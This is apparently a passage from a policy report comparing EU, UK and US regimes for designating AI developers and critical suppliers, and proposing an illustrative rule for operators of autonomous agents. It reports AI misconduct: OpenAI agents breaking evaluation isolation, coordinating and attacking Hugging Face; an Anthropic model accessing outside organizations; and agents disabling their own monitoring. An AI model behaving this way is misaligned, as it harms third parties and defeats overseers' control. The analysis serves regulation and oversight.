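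By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 is above the compute threshold, but a developer releasing an equally capable model today would have a strong case for rebutting the presumption, because the model would score far below GPT-5 and the law's definition compares a model with the most advanced ones. Kimi K2.5 scored much higher than GPT-4 but is below the threshold, so no presumption applies to it. Rebuttal can only exempt models that the threshold wrongly covers, so the Commission has to use its power to designate to cover those the threshold misses.

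A developer can also ask the Commission to reassess a model that the Commission has designated by decision. The European Commission's *Article 52* requires "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the designation, and the developer must wait at least six months before asking. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months to ask again. The rule suits models that fall behind as newer ones become more capable. It is less useful to a developer that thinks the original decision was wrong, because the reasons must be new. That developer would have to ask the EU courts to annul the decision.

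### Designation on other criteria

When the Commission itself designates a model, it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models* reproduces them. The first three are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute. The rest cover the kinds of input and output the model handles, its benchmark results, its autonomy, the tools it can use, and its numbers of business and end users. The annex presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its developer has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

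The last of these criteria covers a case that the Carnegie proposal's spending trigger would miss, that of a small company running a service on which many hospitals depend. The Commission could designate that company's model because of its reach. The criteria also include autonomy and tool use, so the Commission could consider how a model works as an agent, though it has called its regulatory thinking on AI agents preliminary. The annex gives no weights, and no thresholds except the figure of 10,000 users, so a developer whose model was trained with fewer than 10^25 operations cannot work out in advance whether the Commission will designate it.

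The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, can prompt a designation by sending the Commission a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the conditions in Article 51. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on these alerts in the year from August 2025, when developers already had duties but the Commission could not yet enforce them. But the Commission appointed the panel's members only on June 1, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so there was no panel to send alerts for the first ten months of that year.

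The European Commission must publish and update a list of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Its announcement that enforcement had begun, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), named no models and gave no number of notifications. The Commission appears not to have designated any model on the Annex XIII criteria. Epoch AI had counted more than 30 publicly known models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, so the category should by now contain several dozen. Without the list, a hospital or bank that builds on a model cannot easily check whether the extra rules apply to that model, and researchers cannot tell which developers have failed to notify the Commission.

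### What developers of these models must do

Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk:

- evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model;
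- report serious incidents and corrective measures to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Most developers show compliance through a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission approved in 2025. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a developer writes a framework for managing risk, much as California requires. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the code, xAI signed only that chapter, and Meta refused to sign. According to the copy of Article 55 in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a developer that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of complying.

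The code lists a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model as reportable in its own right and asks for a first report within five days. California's SB 53 defines incidents more narrowly, and its definition did not cover the attack on Hugging Face.

The penalties are also much larger than California's. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the hypothetical large laboratory with revenue of $20 billion, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. Officials can also demand access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

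These duties still depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. In an open letter of November 2026, three civil society groups and several researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). Of the AI Office's 140 staff, 40 work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*), and they are responsible for every model in the category.

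### Enforcement since August 2026

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026. The Commission had said it would keep using informal "technical compliance dialogues" first and turn to formal powers when those were not enough. An implementing regulation in force since August 10 sets out how the Commission evaluates models and conducts cases that may end in a fine. Developers can see the file and reply in writing to preliminary findings, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. MetLife, by contrast, had complained that FSOC denied it the full record.

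On August 24 the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. According to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On September 11 Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and mentioned the power to recall models (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

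He was responding to the summer's escapes. Besides the attack on Hugging Face, an Anthropic model had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during testing. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the first requests to leading developers covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. The Commission later asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. On October 9 the Scientific Panel held a special meeting on loss of control.

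*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. As of December 6, the Commission had fined nobody and said it had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The main legal obstacle is that the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, and lawyers told reporters in October that this exemption puts them outside the Act. People who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could still show a failure to assess risk during internal research. Article 55 gives the Commission some support for that view, since it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its sale or use. The exemption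 also ends at release, so it should not protect a company whose escaped model was already available to customers.

The Commission's case is weaker if the model was unreleased. The Article 55 duties apply to models a developer has placed on the market, and a successor still in testing may count as a separate model that they do not yet cover. A court could accept that reading, even though it would exempt the period when the summer's most serious incidents took place. EU law would then have the same gap as a law that applied only at release, despite requiring notification much earlier.

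### ChatGPT as a designated service

In 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which sets extra duties for online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The designation applies to the service, and OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks ChatGPT poses, such as those to elections, fundamental rights and children, and pay for independent audits.

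In Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), policy researcher Lena-Maria Böswald argues that the Digital Services Act should be the main framework for risks from ChatGPT's design and use. That law does not regulate how developers train models, so the AI Act is still needed for training. She thinks the remaining gap is institutional, because separate Commission teams enforce the two laws, and she recommends that they share a risk matrix. A shared matrix is sensible because a service's user numbers and its model's capability can change independently. If OpenAI put a weaker model into ChatGPT without losing users, the service would remain designated under the Digital Services Act, while the model might not be designated under the AI Act.

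Neither law is designed for the risk that one supplier's failure will stop many businesses from operating. The Commission's list of systemic risks from AI models covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, but does not mention outages. Financial regulators have done more to address the risk of supplier failure.

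### Critical suppliers under DORA

DORA, which has applied since January 2025, starts from the fact that many financial firms run on the same few suppliers of computing. The European supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets jointly designate "critical ICT third-party service providers", where ICT stands for information and communication technology. They apply four criteria:

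- the effect on financial services if the supplier suffered a large operational failure, given how many firms use it and how large they are;
- the systemic importance of the firms that rely on it;
- how far those firms depend on it for critical or important functions, including through subcontractors;
- how hard it would be to replace.

These criteria resemble FSOC's interest in interconnectedness and substitutability, but they leave out the supplier's own finances, such as Amazon's leverage. The supervisors assess what would happen to banks if Amazon's servers stopped.

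The evidence for designation comes from the registers that financial firms must keep of their technology contracts. National authorities collected these registers in 2025, and the supervisors then notified the suppliers they considered critical. Each supplier had six weeks to reply with a reasoned statement. Suppliers can also challenge a designation in the EU courts, and a supplier left off the list can ask to be added. The supervisors update the list every year.

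The first list, published on November 18, 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, as well as IBM, Oracle, SAP, Bloomberg, Deutsche Telekom and the data center operator Equinix. It contained no company whose main business is developing AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models, but regulators listed them because banks depend on their computing services.

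Nothing in DORA excludes AI developers. Its definition of ICT services covers digital and data services supplied on an ongoing basis, which easily includes access to a language model. A developer would qualify for designation once enough important firms used it for critical functions and could not readily switch. Detecting that dependence is harder. Suppose 100 banks buy access to the same model through cloud companies, 40 through one, 35 through a second and 25 through a third. No cloud company serves more than 40 of the banks, but a fault in the model would reach all 100. Supervisors would notice this shared dependence only if the registers also named the developer as a subcontractor.

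One of the three authorities becomes the lead overseer of each designated company. It can demand information, inspect premises and recommend changes to matters such as security and subcontracting. If the company withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of the company's average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. For the invented laboratory with $20 billion of revenue, the maximum would be about $550,000 a day, or roughly $100 million in total over six months.

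Recommendations under DORA are not binding. The supplier has 60 days to say that it will follow them or explain why not, much as a regulator may answer FSOC under section 120. DORA has a stronger last step, in which national supervisors can require financial firms to suspend or end their use of the supplier until it deals with the risk. This puts the pressure on customers that the supervisors already control, and avoids having to license a technology company. This step would be hard to use against a supplier that is critical because banks cannot leave it quickly.

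### The United Kingdom's critical third parties

The British regime is based on the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025. The Treasury can designate a supplier if a failure or disruption in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury must consider how important the services are to essential financial activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. It must also consult the financial regulators, notify the supplier and consider any representations the supplier makes. Once designated, the supplier can challenge the decision only through judicial review.

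Designation applies to the company, but most of the rules apply to its "systemic third party services", those whose disruption could cause systemic harm. A cloud company that also has a shopping business would not have to run that business to the same standard. The supplier must map the resources behind its systemic services, test its ability to recover, and report incidents to the regulators and its customers. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority can investigate a designated supplier, give it directions, censure it publicly and restrict its dealings with financial firms.

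The Treasury was slow to use the power. After an outage at Amazon Web Services disrupted several British banks in October 2025, Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, asked ministers why Amazon had not been designated. In a January 2026 report on AI in financial services, the committee noted that the Treasury had still designated nobody. It called on the Treasury to designate, by the end of the year, the AI and cloud providers that finance depends on. This request covers AI providers even if they are not also cloud companies.

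The committee had a good case on outages. A bank that uses an AI model to answer customers or detect fraud needs a plan for when the model is unavailable, and regulators can check the supplier's part of that plan only if they have authority over the supplier. The regime would do less about a model that stays available but misjudges the same kind of loan at every bank. The statutory test concerns failure or disruption in a service, and a supplier could argue that its service was working normally. Losses from such misjudgments would be correlated across many lenders, each of which had chosen to use the model. A rule on how lenders validate and monitor models would address those losses more directly than designating the developer.

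## Rules for deploying autonomous AI agents, whoever deploys them

A rule requiring lenders to check the models they use would be activity-based, because it would apply to anyone who lends. Legislators could regulate autonomous agents in the same way, with rules for whoever runs them. The damage an agent can do depends only partly on who trained the model. A model that can do little by itself when answering questions in a chat window can do far more if someone gives it a payment card or a company's passwords, and more still if thousands of copies run at once.

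Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent makes a costly mistake in one of every 10,000 actions and that a spending limit caps the cost of each mistake at $200. A person whose agent takes 50 actions a day would see a mistake about every 200 days. A company with 20,000 such agents would see about 100 mistakes a day, costing up to $20,000. If one misleading web page fooled all of its agents at once, the company could lose $4 million. The person and the company use the same model from the same developer, so a regulatory trigger based on training compute or research spending would not distinguish between them.

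Agents also affect one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July together reached milestones none could have reached alone. Testing one agent at a time would have revealed little about that danger.

Agents are a good but imperfect candidate for an activity-based rule under the test that Borio and colleagues propose. They can do serious harm while the firm running them is nowhere near insolvency, as in OpenAI's case. But regulators cannot ignore the rest of the firm, because the danger depends on how many agents it runs and what those agents can access together.

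### Use-based laws in Texas and Colorado

Most activity-based AI laws so far regulate particular uses of AI, and two American states have struggled to write them. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione introduced HB 1709 in December 2024 to prevent discrimination by AI systems. Fortune (2025) predicted another "furious battle" over a state AI bill, after the one over California's SB 1047.

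The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 1709* defined a "consequential decision" as any decision that significantly affects consumers' access to any of 13 kinds of service or process, or the price or terms they are offered. The 13 kinds ranged from parole and health care to transportation, voting and "constitutionally protected services or products". Because the definition included effects on price, setting taxi fares with software might have counted as a consequential decision.

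The bill applied to an AI system that was a "substantial factor" in such a decision, meaning that its output was likely to alter the outcome and weighed more than any other factor. This test was much narrower than the one in an earlier draft, which covered any contributing factor, but it was hard to apply. A lender that combined a credit score, an applicant's income and an AI assessment would have had to work out which weighed most before it knew whether the law applied.

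The bill also excluded calculators, spreadsheets, spell-checkers and similar tools, unless they were a substantial factor in a consequential decision. This exclusion had almost no effect, because the bill already covered only systems that were a substantial factor in such decisions.

The bill imposed heavy duties even though it was unclear when they applied. A company using a covered system had to assess its impact every year and within 90 days of any substantial modification, and had to tell each consumer which factors the decision would use. The bill exempted small businesses, as defined by the federal Small Business Administration, so Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of a small firm advertising a job does not fit this version. A larger employer might still have had to ask whether a social network made a consequential decision when it chose who saw the employer's advertisement.

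Capriglione's bill did not pass. A new bill replaced it in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology legislation. Governor Greg Abbott signed the new bill, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), on June 22. The law drops the impact assessments and instead prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI, such as encouraging people to harm themselves.

Colorado passed a broad use-based law, SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required impact assessments and risk-management programs for AI systems that made consequential decisions or were a substantial factor in them. Governor Jared Polis signed it but complained of its "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, and LawFuel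 reports that the federal government had never before tried to invalidate a state AI law. Three days later a federal magistrate judge froze enforcement.

Colorado's legislature replaced the state's AI law in May, before it took effect, by votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* compares the old and new versions.

| | Texas HB 1709 | Colorado SB 24-205 | Colorado SB 26-189 |
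|---|---|---|---|
| **Covered systems** | Those that weigh more than any other factor | Those that make the decision or are a "substantial factor" | Those that "materially influence" the decision |
| **Impact assessments** | Yearly | Required | None |
| **Status** | Replaced by a narrower bill in 2025 | Repealed in May 2026 before taking effect | Due to take effect January 1, 2027 |

The new trigger is fairly wide. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, an AI output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking applicants. Legislators narrowed the law in other ways, limiting it to seven fields, including jobs, housing, lending and health care, and excluding advertising, fraud prevention and routine decisions.

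They also made the duties much lighter. A company must give notice that it uses such a system. If the decision goes against someone, the company must explain the system's role within 30 days, and the person can ask for corrections to inaccurate data and for human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". Both states' experience suggests that a law with a wide trigger is much easier to pass when its duties are light.

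The attorney general has to write rules for the new law by January 1, and his office published an interim draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that companies would see the final rules only shortly before the rules applied. The Chamber wants at least twelve months' notice. The April court order bars enforcement of any replacement law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, so enforcement could start later if xAI pursues that request.

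Even a well-drafted law like Colorado's would cover only some of what agents do. It would apply to an agent that rejected a tenant but not to one that emptied a company's bank account or broke into a server, because neither is a decision about a person in one of the seven fields it covers. The law's main remedy also comes after the event. A landlord can reverse a rejection, but a company may be unable to recover a payment or restore deleted data. Rules for agents therefore need controls that work before an action takes effect.

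### The market access rule and Knight Capital

Stock markets have had such controls for more than a decade. Exchanges accept orders only from their members, so most investors have to trade through a broker. In the 2000s some brokers let customers' trading programs send orders under the broker's identifier without checking the orders first. The SEC ended this practice, known as naked access, with the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5), adopted in November 2010.

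The rule applies to any broker that trades directly on an exchange or gives customers access to one. The broker must have controls that automatically reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size looks like an error. With narrow exceptions, the broker must have direct and exclusive control over them. The broker must review them every year, and its chief executive must certify them.

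Market access triggers the SEC's rule, so the agency did not have to define an algorithm or ask who wrote one. Orders from people and programs go through the same checks. The duty falls on brokers, which know their customers and can refuse their orders, and the SEC can supervise a few thousand brokers instead of every trader. The trigger is activity-based, but the capital limits are partly entity-based in Borio and colleagues' sense, because they depend on how much a firm can afford to lose in total.

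The rule had been in force for about a year when Knight Capital, one of the largest American stock traders, lost control of its software on August 1, 2012. According to the SEC's order of October 2013, Knight had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. The eighth still had an old, unused function, and the new instructions switched it on. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system sent millions of orders in 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares in 154 stocks.

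Knight lost more than $460 million. A group of investors rescued it within days, and it merged with a rival the following year.

Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not linked it to any system that could block orders. Before the market opened, its computers had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule.

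The rule did not prevent the loss, but it let the SEC penalize Knight for lacking the required controls without showing that anyone had meant to cause harm. Two of Knight's failures also matter for agents. First, its alerts depended on staff who did not read them. Second, it had no limit on the total across orders that was connected to the system sending them. Only such a limit could have stopped the software early, because the average trade that morning was for about 100 shares and a limit on the size of each order would have blocked very little.

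The precedent has one major weakness, which is that every order to an exchange passes through a broker, but an agent on the internet may not pass through any comparable gatekeeper. A bank can stop an agent's payment, but no intermediary can similarly stop the agent from reaching someone else's server.

### Registering agents

A business that deals with an AI agent may not know who launched it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, proposes that the law require agents to register, as companies do. Someone who wants to sue a company can look up where to send the legal papers in a public register, without tracing the shareholders. An agent that signs contracts, hires people and sells goods for days without supervision has no such entry. The user who launched it may be liable, but a supplier with an unpaid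 invoice may be unable to find that user.

Under Hadfield's proposal, each agent would be registered with a durable public identity linked to an accountable person or business. If legislators one day made agents legal persons that could own property and go to court, as companies can, the register would also have to record each agent's assets. Registration is useful whether or not agents become legal persons, so legislators could set up the register before deciding who should be liable.

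Those who deal with agents would enforce the system. They would have to check an agent's registration, much as employers must check that a new employee may work in the country. If an agent broke the rules, the regulator could revoke its registration, and people and businesses would have to stop dealing with it. Hadfield calls this a form of "off-switch". Private registers could also identify agents, but she notes that they would bind only their members.

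This would turn every business that deals with an agent into a gatekeeper. It should work fairly well for agents that buy and sell, because the other party can refuse the deal. It would do much less to stop break-ins, since an intruder does not need the victim's agreement and has no reason to show its identifier.

Registering every agent separately would also be difficult, because a company can start 10,000 copies of an agent and delete them an hour later. During the July incident, the agents chose their own names and gave one another tasks. METR sampled 30 agents and traced the assignments of nine to a single coordinating agent. It would be more practical to register the operator, meaning the person or company running the agents, and link every agent to that entry. The operator is also the party that can pay damages.

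Official frameworks for agents have so far mostly been voluntary. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. It advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, and to decide in advance which steps need human approval. The following month, the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, including ones for agents' security and identity. Neither obliges operators to do anything, though legislators could use this work to write detailed duties.

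### An illustrative rule

The rule below is an illustration, not a proposal from any government, and its thresholds are invented.

*Section 1. Who is covered.* This rule applies to anyone who runs autonomous agents that together can do either of the following without a person approving each action:

- spend or commit more than $10,000 a day;
- send more than 100,000 requests a day to computers that belong to other people.

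Testing counts as running. Agents in a closed environment count if they could do either of these things outside it.

*Section 2. What operators must do.* An operator must:

1. limit in advance what all its agents together may spend and which outside systems they may reach, and enforce the limits with controls that the agents cannot change;
2. monitor the agents while they run, and be able to stop all of them within ten minutes;
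3. register with the regulator, and give each agent an identifier that leads to the registration;
4. report to the regulator and to anyone affected within 72 hours of learning that an agent has exceeded its limits, whether or not it caused harm, and keep the records for an independent investigator.

*Section 3. What gatekeepers must do.* Banks, payment companies and cloud providers must check the registration of any operator whose agents exceed either threshold through their services, and must stop serving its agents if the regulator revokes the registration.

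The first two duties follow the market access rule. The registration duty follows Hadfield, except that operators register once for all their agents. The reporting duty addresses a gap in California's SB 53, which did not require a report on the attack on Hugging Face. After that attack, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious, ideally with independent researchers, according to The Decoder.

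### A bank's agents

Suppose a bank uses 300 agents to handle disputed card payments and lets them approve refunds of up to $500. On a normal day they approve 4,000 refunds averaging $60, or $240,000. The rule covers the bank, which sets a daily limit of $400,000. If a faulty update made the agents pay $500 on every claim, they would pay out $2 million on a day with the usual number of claims. The limit would stop them after 800 refunds. Customers with genuine claims would have to wait until staff fixed the problem, but that would do much less harm than the extra payouts.

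The rule suits the bank because a supervisor already inspects its controls and could add this one. However, Monitaur, a company that sells AI governance software, says that the Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, SR 26-2, leaves out agents. Monitaur has a commercial reason to point out gaps, but if it is right, a bank's refund agents could receive less scrutiny than its credit-scoring formula.

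The rule does not address whether the agents treat customers fairly. If the same agents decided who received a loan, the bank would also need to provide something like the notice and human review that Colorado requires. The rule also would not reveal a fault shared by many banks. If 50 banks installed the same faulty update, each could stay within its own $400,000 limit while together they lost $20 million in a day. To catch that, a regulator would have to combine the banks' reports or set requirements for the supplier.

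### A hobbyist with an open-weight model

The second case is a hobbyist who runs an open-weight model at home. Her agent sorts her email, spends up to $200 a day on electronic parts, and sends about 3,000 requests a day to other people's computers. The rule does not cover her, which seems right because most of the harm from a mistake would fall on her.

The harder case is a hobbyist who tells the same agent to attack a hospital. A single agent can do serious damage without crossing either threshold. Epoch found that an open-weight model could build working browser attacks for about $1,000 each, which suggests that such an attack would cost far less than $10,000. Thresholds low enough to cover the hobbyist would also cover a very large number of harmless users, and an attacker would not register anyway. Checks by gatekeepers would help little if the agent runs on the attacker's own computer.

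Criminal law already prohibits the attack, so the remaining options are to make the hospital's systems harder to break into and to regulate what developers release. The illustrative rule would therefore not replace rules for developers, who decide which model weights to publish and so which agents the hobbyist can run.

### OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and use weaknesses in software. Tens of thousands of agents took part, some running on an unreleased model. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on July 11. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of them impossible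 tasks. Some agents joined the attack although they recognized in their reasoning that it was outside their task.

This is the most detailed independent account, but it has limits. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI. To read more than a thousand long records, they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact nonpublic information, although METR says that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

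The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable." It alleges that OpenAI removes safeguards from models during testing, ignored or missed signs of escapes in the preceding weeks, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports since the attack.

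The illustrative rule would cover the evaluation only because it applies to tests and depends on what agents could do outside a closed environment. Otherwise, OpenAI could reply that it never gave the agents permission to reach anyone else's computers. A rule triggered by the permissions an operator grants would miss agents that exceed them.

The monitoring duty would probably have mattered most. Agents began using the message board on the evening of July 8, and within a few hours more than 50 of them had sent over 1,000 messages. OpenAI therefore had more than two days to notice before the attack began. If the complaint is accurate, the reporting duty would also have required OpenAI to tell the regulator about any earlier escapes it knew of.

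Registration would have done little. It might have helped Hugging Face identify the operator sooner, but only if the agents had shown their identifiers during the break-in. To find out who is attacking it, a company needs good records from its own systems and from the cloud providers involved.

The hardest duty to meet is the one requiring controls that agents cannot change. Boone writes that, according to the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If a leading developer has trouble building such controls, a smaller company may comply on paper without being safe. The regulator would have to test the controls rather than rely on an operator's certificate.

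### Vague scope, millions of operators and no regulator

The meaning of "a person approving each action" is open to dispute. An employee who approves 500 actions an hour has about seven seconds for each, and it would be odd to call that supervision. California's new regulations on automated decisions, which take effect on January 1, 2027, contain a usable test. As Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC*, a human reviewer counts only if the person knows how to interpret the system's output, analyzes it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A rule for agents could adopt the same test.

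Defining an agent is a harder problem. The SEC avoided it by covering every order, whoever or whatever placed it. A rule that covered all software spending more than $10,000 a day would include ordinary payroll systems, so the illustrative rule needs the word "autonomous", and some programs will be hard to classify. Misclassifying them should not do much harm, because a company whose software makes large automatic payments ought to have spending limits anyway.

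The clause on closed environments is the vaguest part of the rule. Fifty agents that summarize documents on a private network could exceed 100,000 requests a day if each sent 2,500 outside the network, so a small business might be covered without realizing it. A legislature could limit the clause to tests of hacking ability, or to agents whose operator has removed the model's safeguards. Either version would cover very few small businesses but, if the complaint is right about the safeguards, would still cover OpenAI's evaluation.

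A serious objection to any activity-based rule is the number of people who might run agents. Colorado's law has no size exemption and also applies to nonprofits. The attorney general's office has tried to reassure companies by saying it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replies that such a statement does not bind the office and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. That criticism is fair, and a fixed threshold would work better because a company can check in advance whether it is covered. The rule could count all agents under common control, as the state laws on frontier developers do with revenue, to stop operators from dividing their agents among subsidiaries.

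Using gatekeepers would further reduce the number of parties a regulator has to supervise. It could supervise the main banks, payment companies and cloud providers, and require them to check the operators, much as brokers check traders for the SEC. But these companies would bear the cost of the checks, and some would probably refuse to serve small operators rather than examine them. Requiring checks only for operators above the thresholds should limit such refusals. Changing the thresholds would not help with operators who avoid gatekeepers altogether, as an attacker can by running an agent on a home computer.

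The most difficult objection is that no American agency has general authority over software agents that reach other people's computers. Bank supervisors could impose spending limits on banks' agents, and the SEC already has its rule for brokers. But leaving the matter to existing agencies would recreate the weakness of section 120, under which FSOC can recommend standards but cannot impose them. Attorneys general can act under older laws, as California's lawsuit shows, but only after the damage is done, and a judge would have to decide what safeguards a careful operator should have had.

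Hadfield suggests a way to supply the missing expertise. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private "regulatory service providers" to work out the technical requirements. Each AI company would choose a provider and follow its requirements, and the government would check that the providers' methods achieved the outcomes. The idea, which she developed with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, could draw in technical staff whom agencies struggle to hire. But providers would compete for the companies they regulate, so a lenient one might attract the most customers. The government would still need enough expertise of its own to catch lenient providers.

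A state could act before Congress does. Colorado has already directed its attorney general to write rules on automated decisions, and New York's new office for frontier developers can also write rules. Either approach could extend to agents, although an attorney general's office would need engineers as well as lawyers. Federal opposition would probably continue, but the Justice Department's main argument against Colorado's 2024 law concerned provisions on diversity and discrimination, and a limit on what agents may spend or access would not raise that issue. Opponents would more likely argue that one state should not set rules for agents that operate nationwide.

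## How the AI rules compare with financial designation

The table sets FSOC's designation power beside the main regimes for AI developers and technology suppliers.

| Regime | Trigger | Who decides | Evidence required | Main duties | Exit | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FSOC, section 113** | Distress or activities that could threaten financial stability | FSOC, by a two-thirds vote | A study of the company under ten statutory factors | Federal Reserve supervision, capital and liquidity rules | FSOC reviews each designation yearly | U.S. district court, for arbitrary decisions |
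| **California, New York, Illinois** | 10^26 operations, with full duties above $500 million of revenue | Nobody; the law applies automatically | The developer's compute and revenue | Safety framework, incident reports, audits in Illinois | Full duties end if revenue falls | Mainly when the state sues |
| **EU AI Act** | 10^25 operations, or a Commission decision | The developer, by notifying, or the Commission | Compute, or capability and reach | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | Rebuttal, or reassessment after six months | EU courts |
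| **DORA** | Financial firms' dependence on a supplier | Three EU supervisory authorities | Registers of technology contracts | Inspections, nonbinding recommendations | Yearly update of the list | EU courts |
| **UK critical third parties** | Disruption that could threaten stability or confidence | The Treasury | Importance of the services and their users | Recovery tests, incident reports | The Treasury can revoke | Judicial review |

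The Carnegie spending trigger and the illustrative rule for agents would work like the state laws, applying automatically to anyone past a set number.

### Harm from failure and harm from operation

FSOC's case against MetLife began by assuming that MetLife was close to insolvency. All the harm FSOC expected would have come from MetLife failing to pay what it owed or having to sell its bonds in a hurry. OpenAI was nowhere near insolvency when its agents attacked Hugging Face, and more capital would not have stopped them. Capital protects a bank by absorbing the bank's own losses, but the losses from an AI accident fall mostly on other people.

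A developer's finances still matter in some cases. If a developer closes, its customers lose a service they depend on, and a laboratory short of money might dismiss the staff who guard its model weights. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026), which adapts post-2008 bank rules to AI, suggests addressing the first problem by having developers prepare the equivalent of a bank's "living will", a plan for safely interrupting or retiring a model. Preparing the plan would also reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis.

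The second standard in section 113 is the closer match for harm from operation, since it concerns a company's activities and does not assume the company is in distress. An agent's autonomy and a model's reach would easily fit the characteristics it lists. So would the danger Ball and Ramakrishnan describe, in which a developer combines two models that each pass their own tests, since the list includes the "mix" of activities.

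FSOC has never designated a company under that standard. The best evidence on why is *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2014), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO read the files of eight stage 2 reviews and three stage 3 reviews. FSOC had applied only the distress standard in all of them, including the reviews it dropped. FSOC staff said everyone had agreed that distress was more relevant. FSOC chose the standard before its detailed analysis of the company, and officials at two member agencies could not recall a formal discussion of the choice. GAO recommended procedures for using both standards, and the Treasury neither agreed nor disagreed. Four weeks after the report, FSOC designated MetLife on the distress standard alone.

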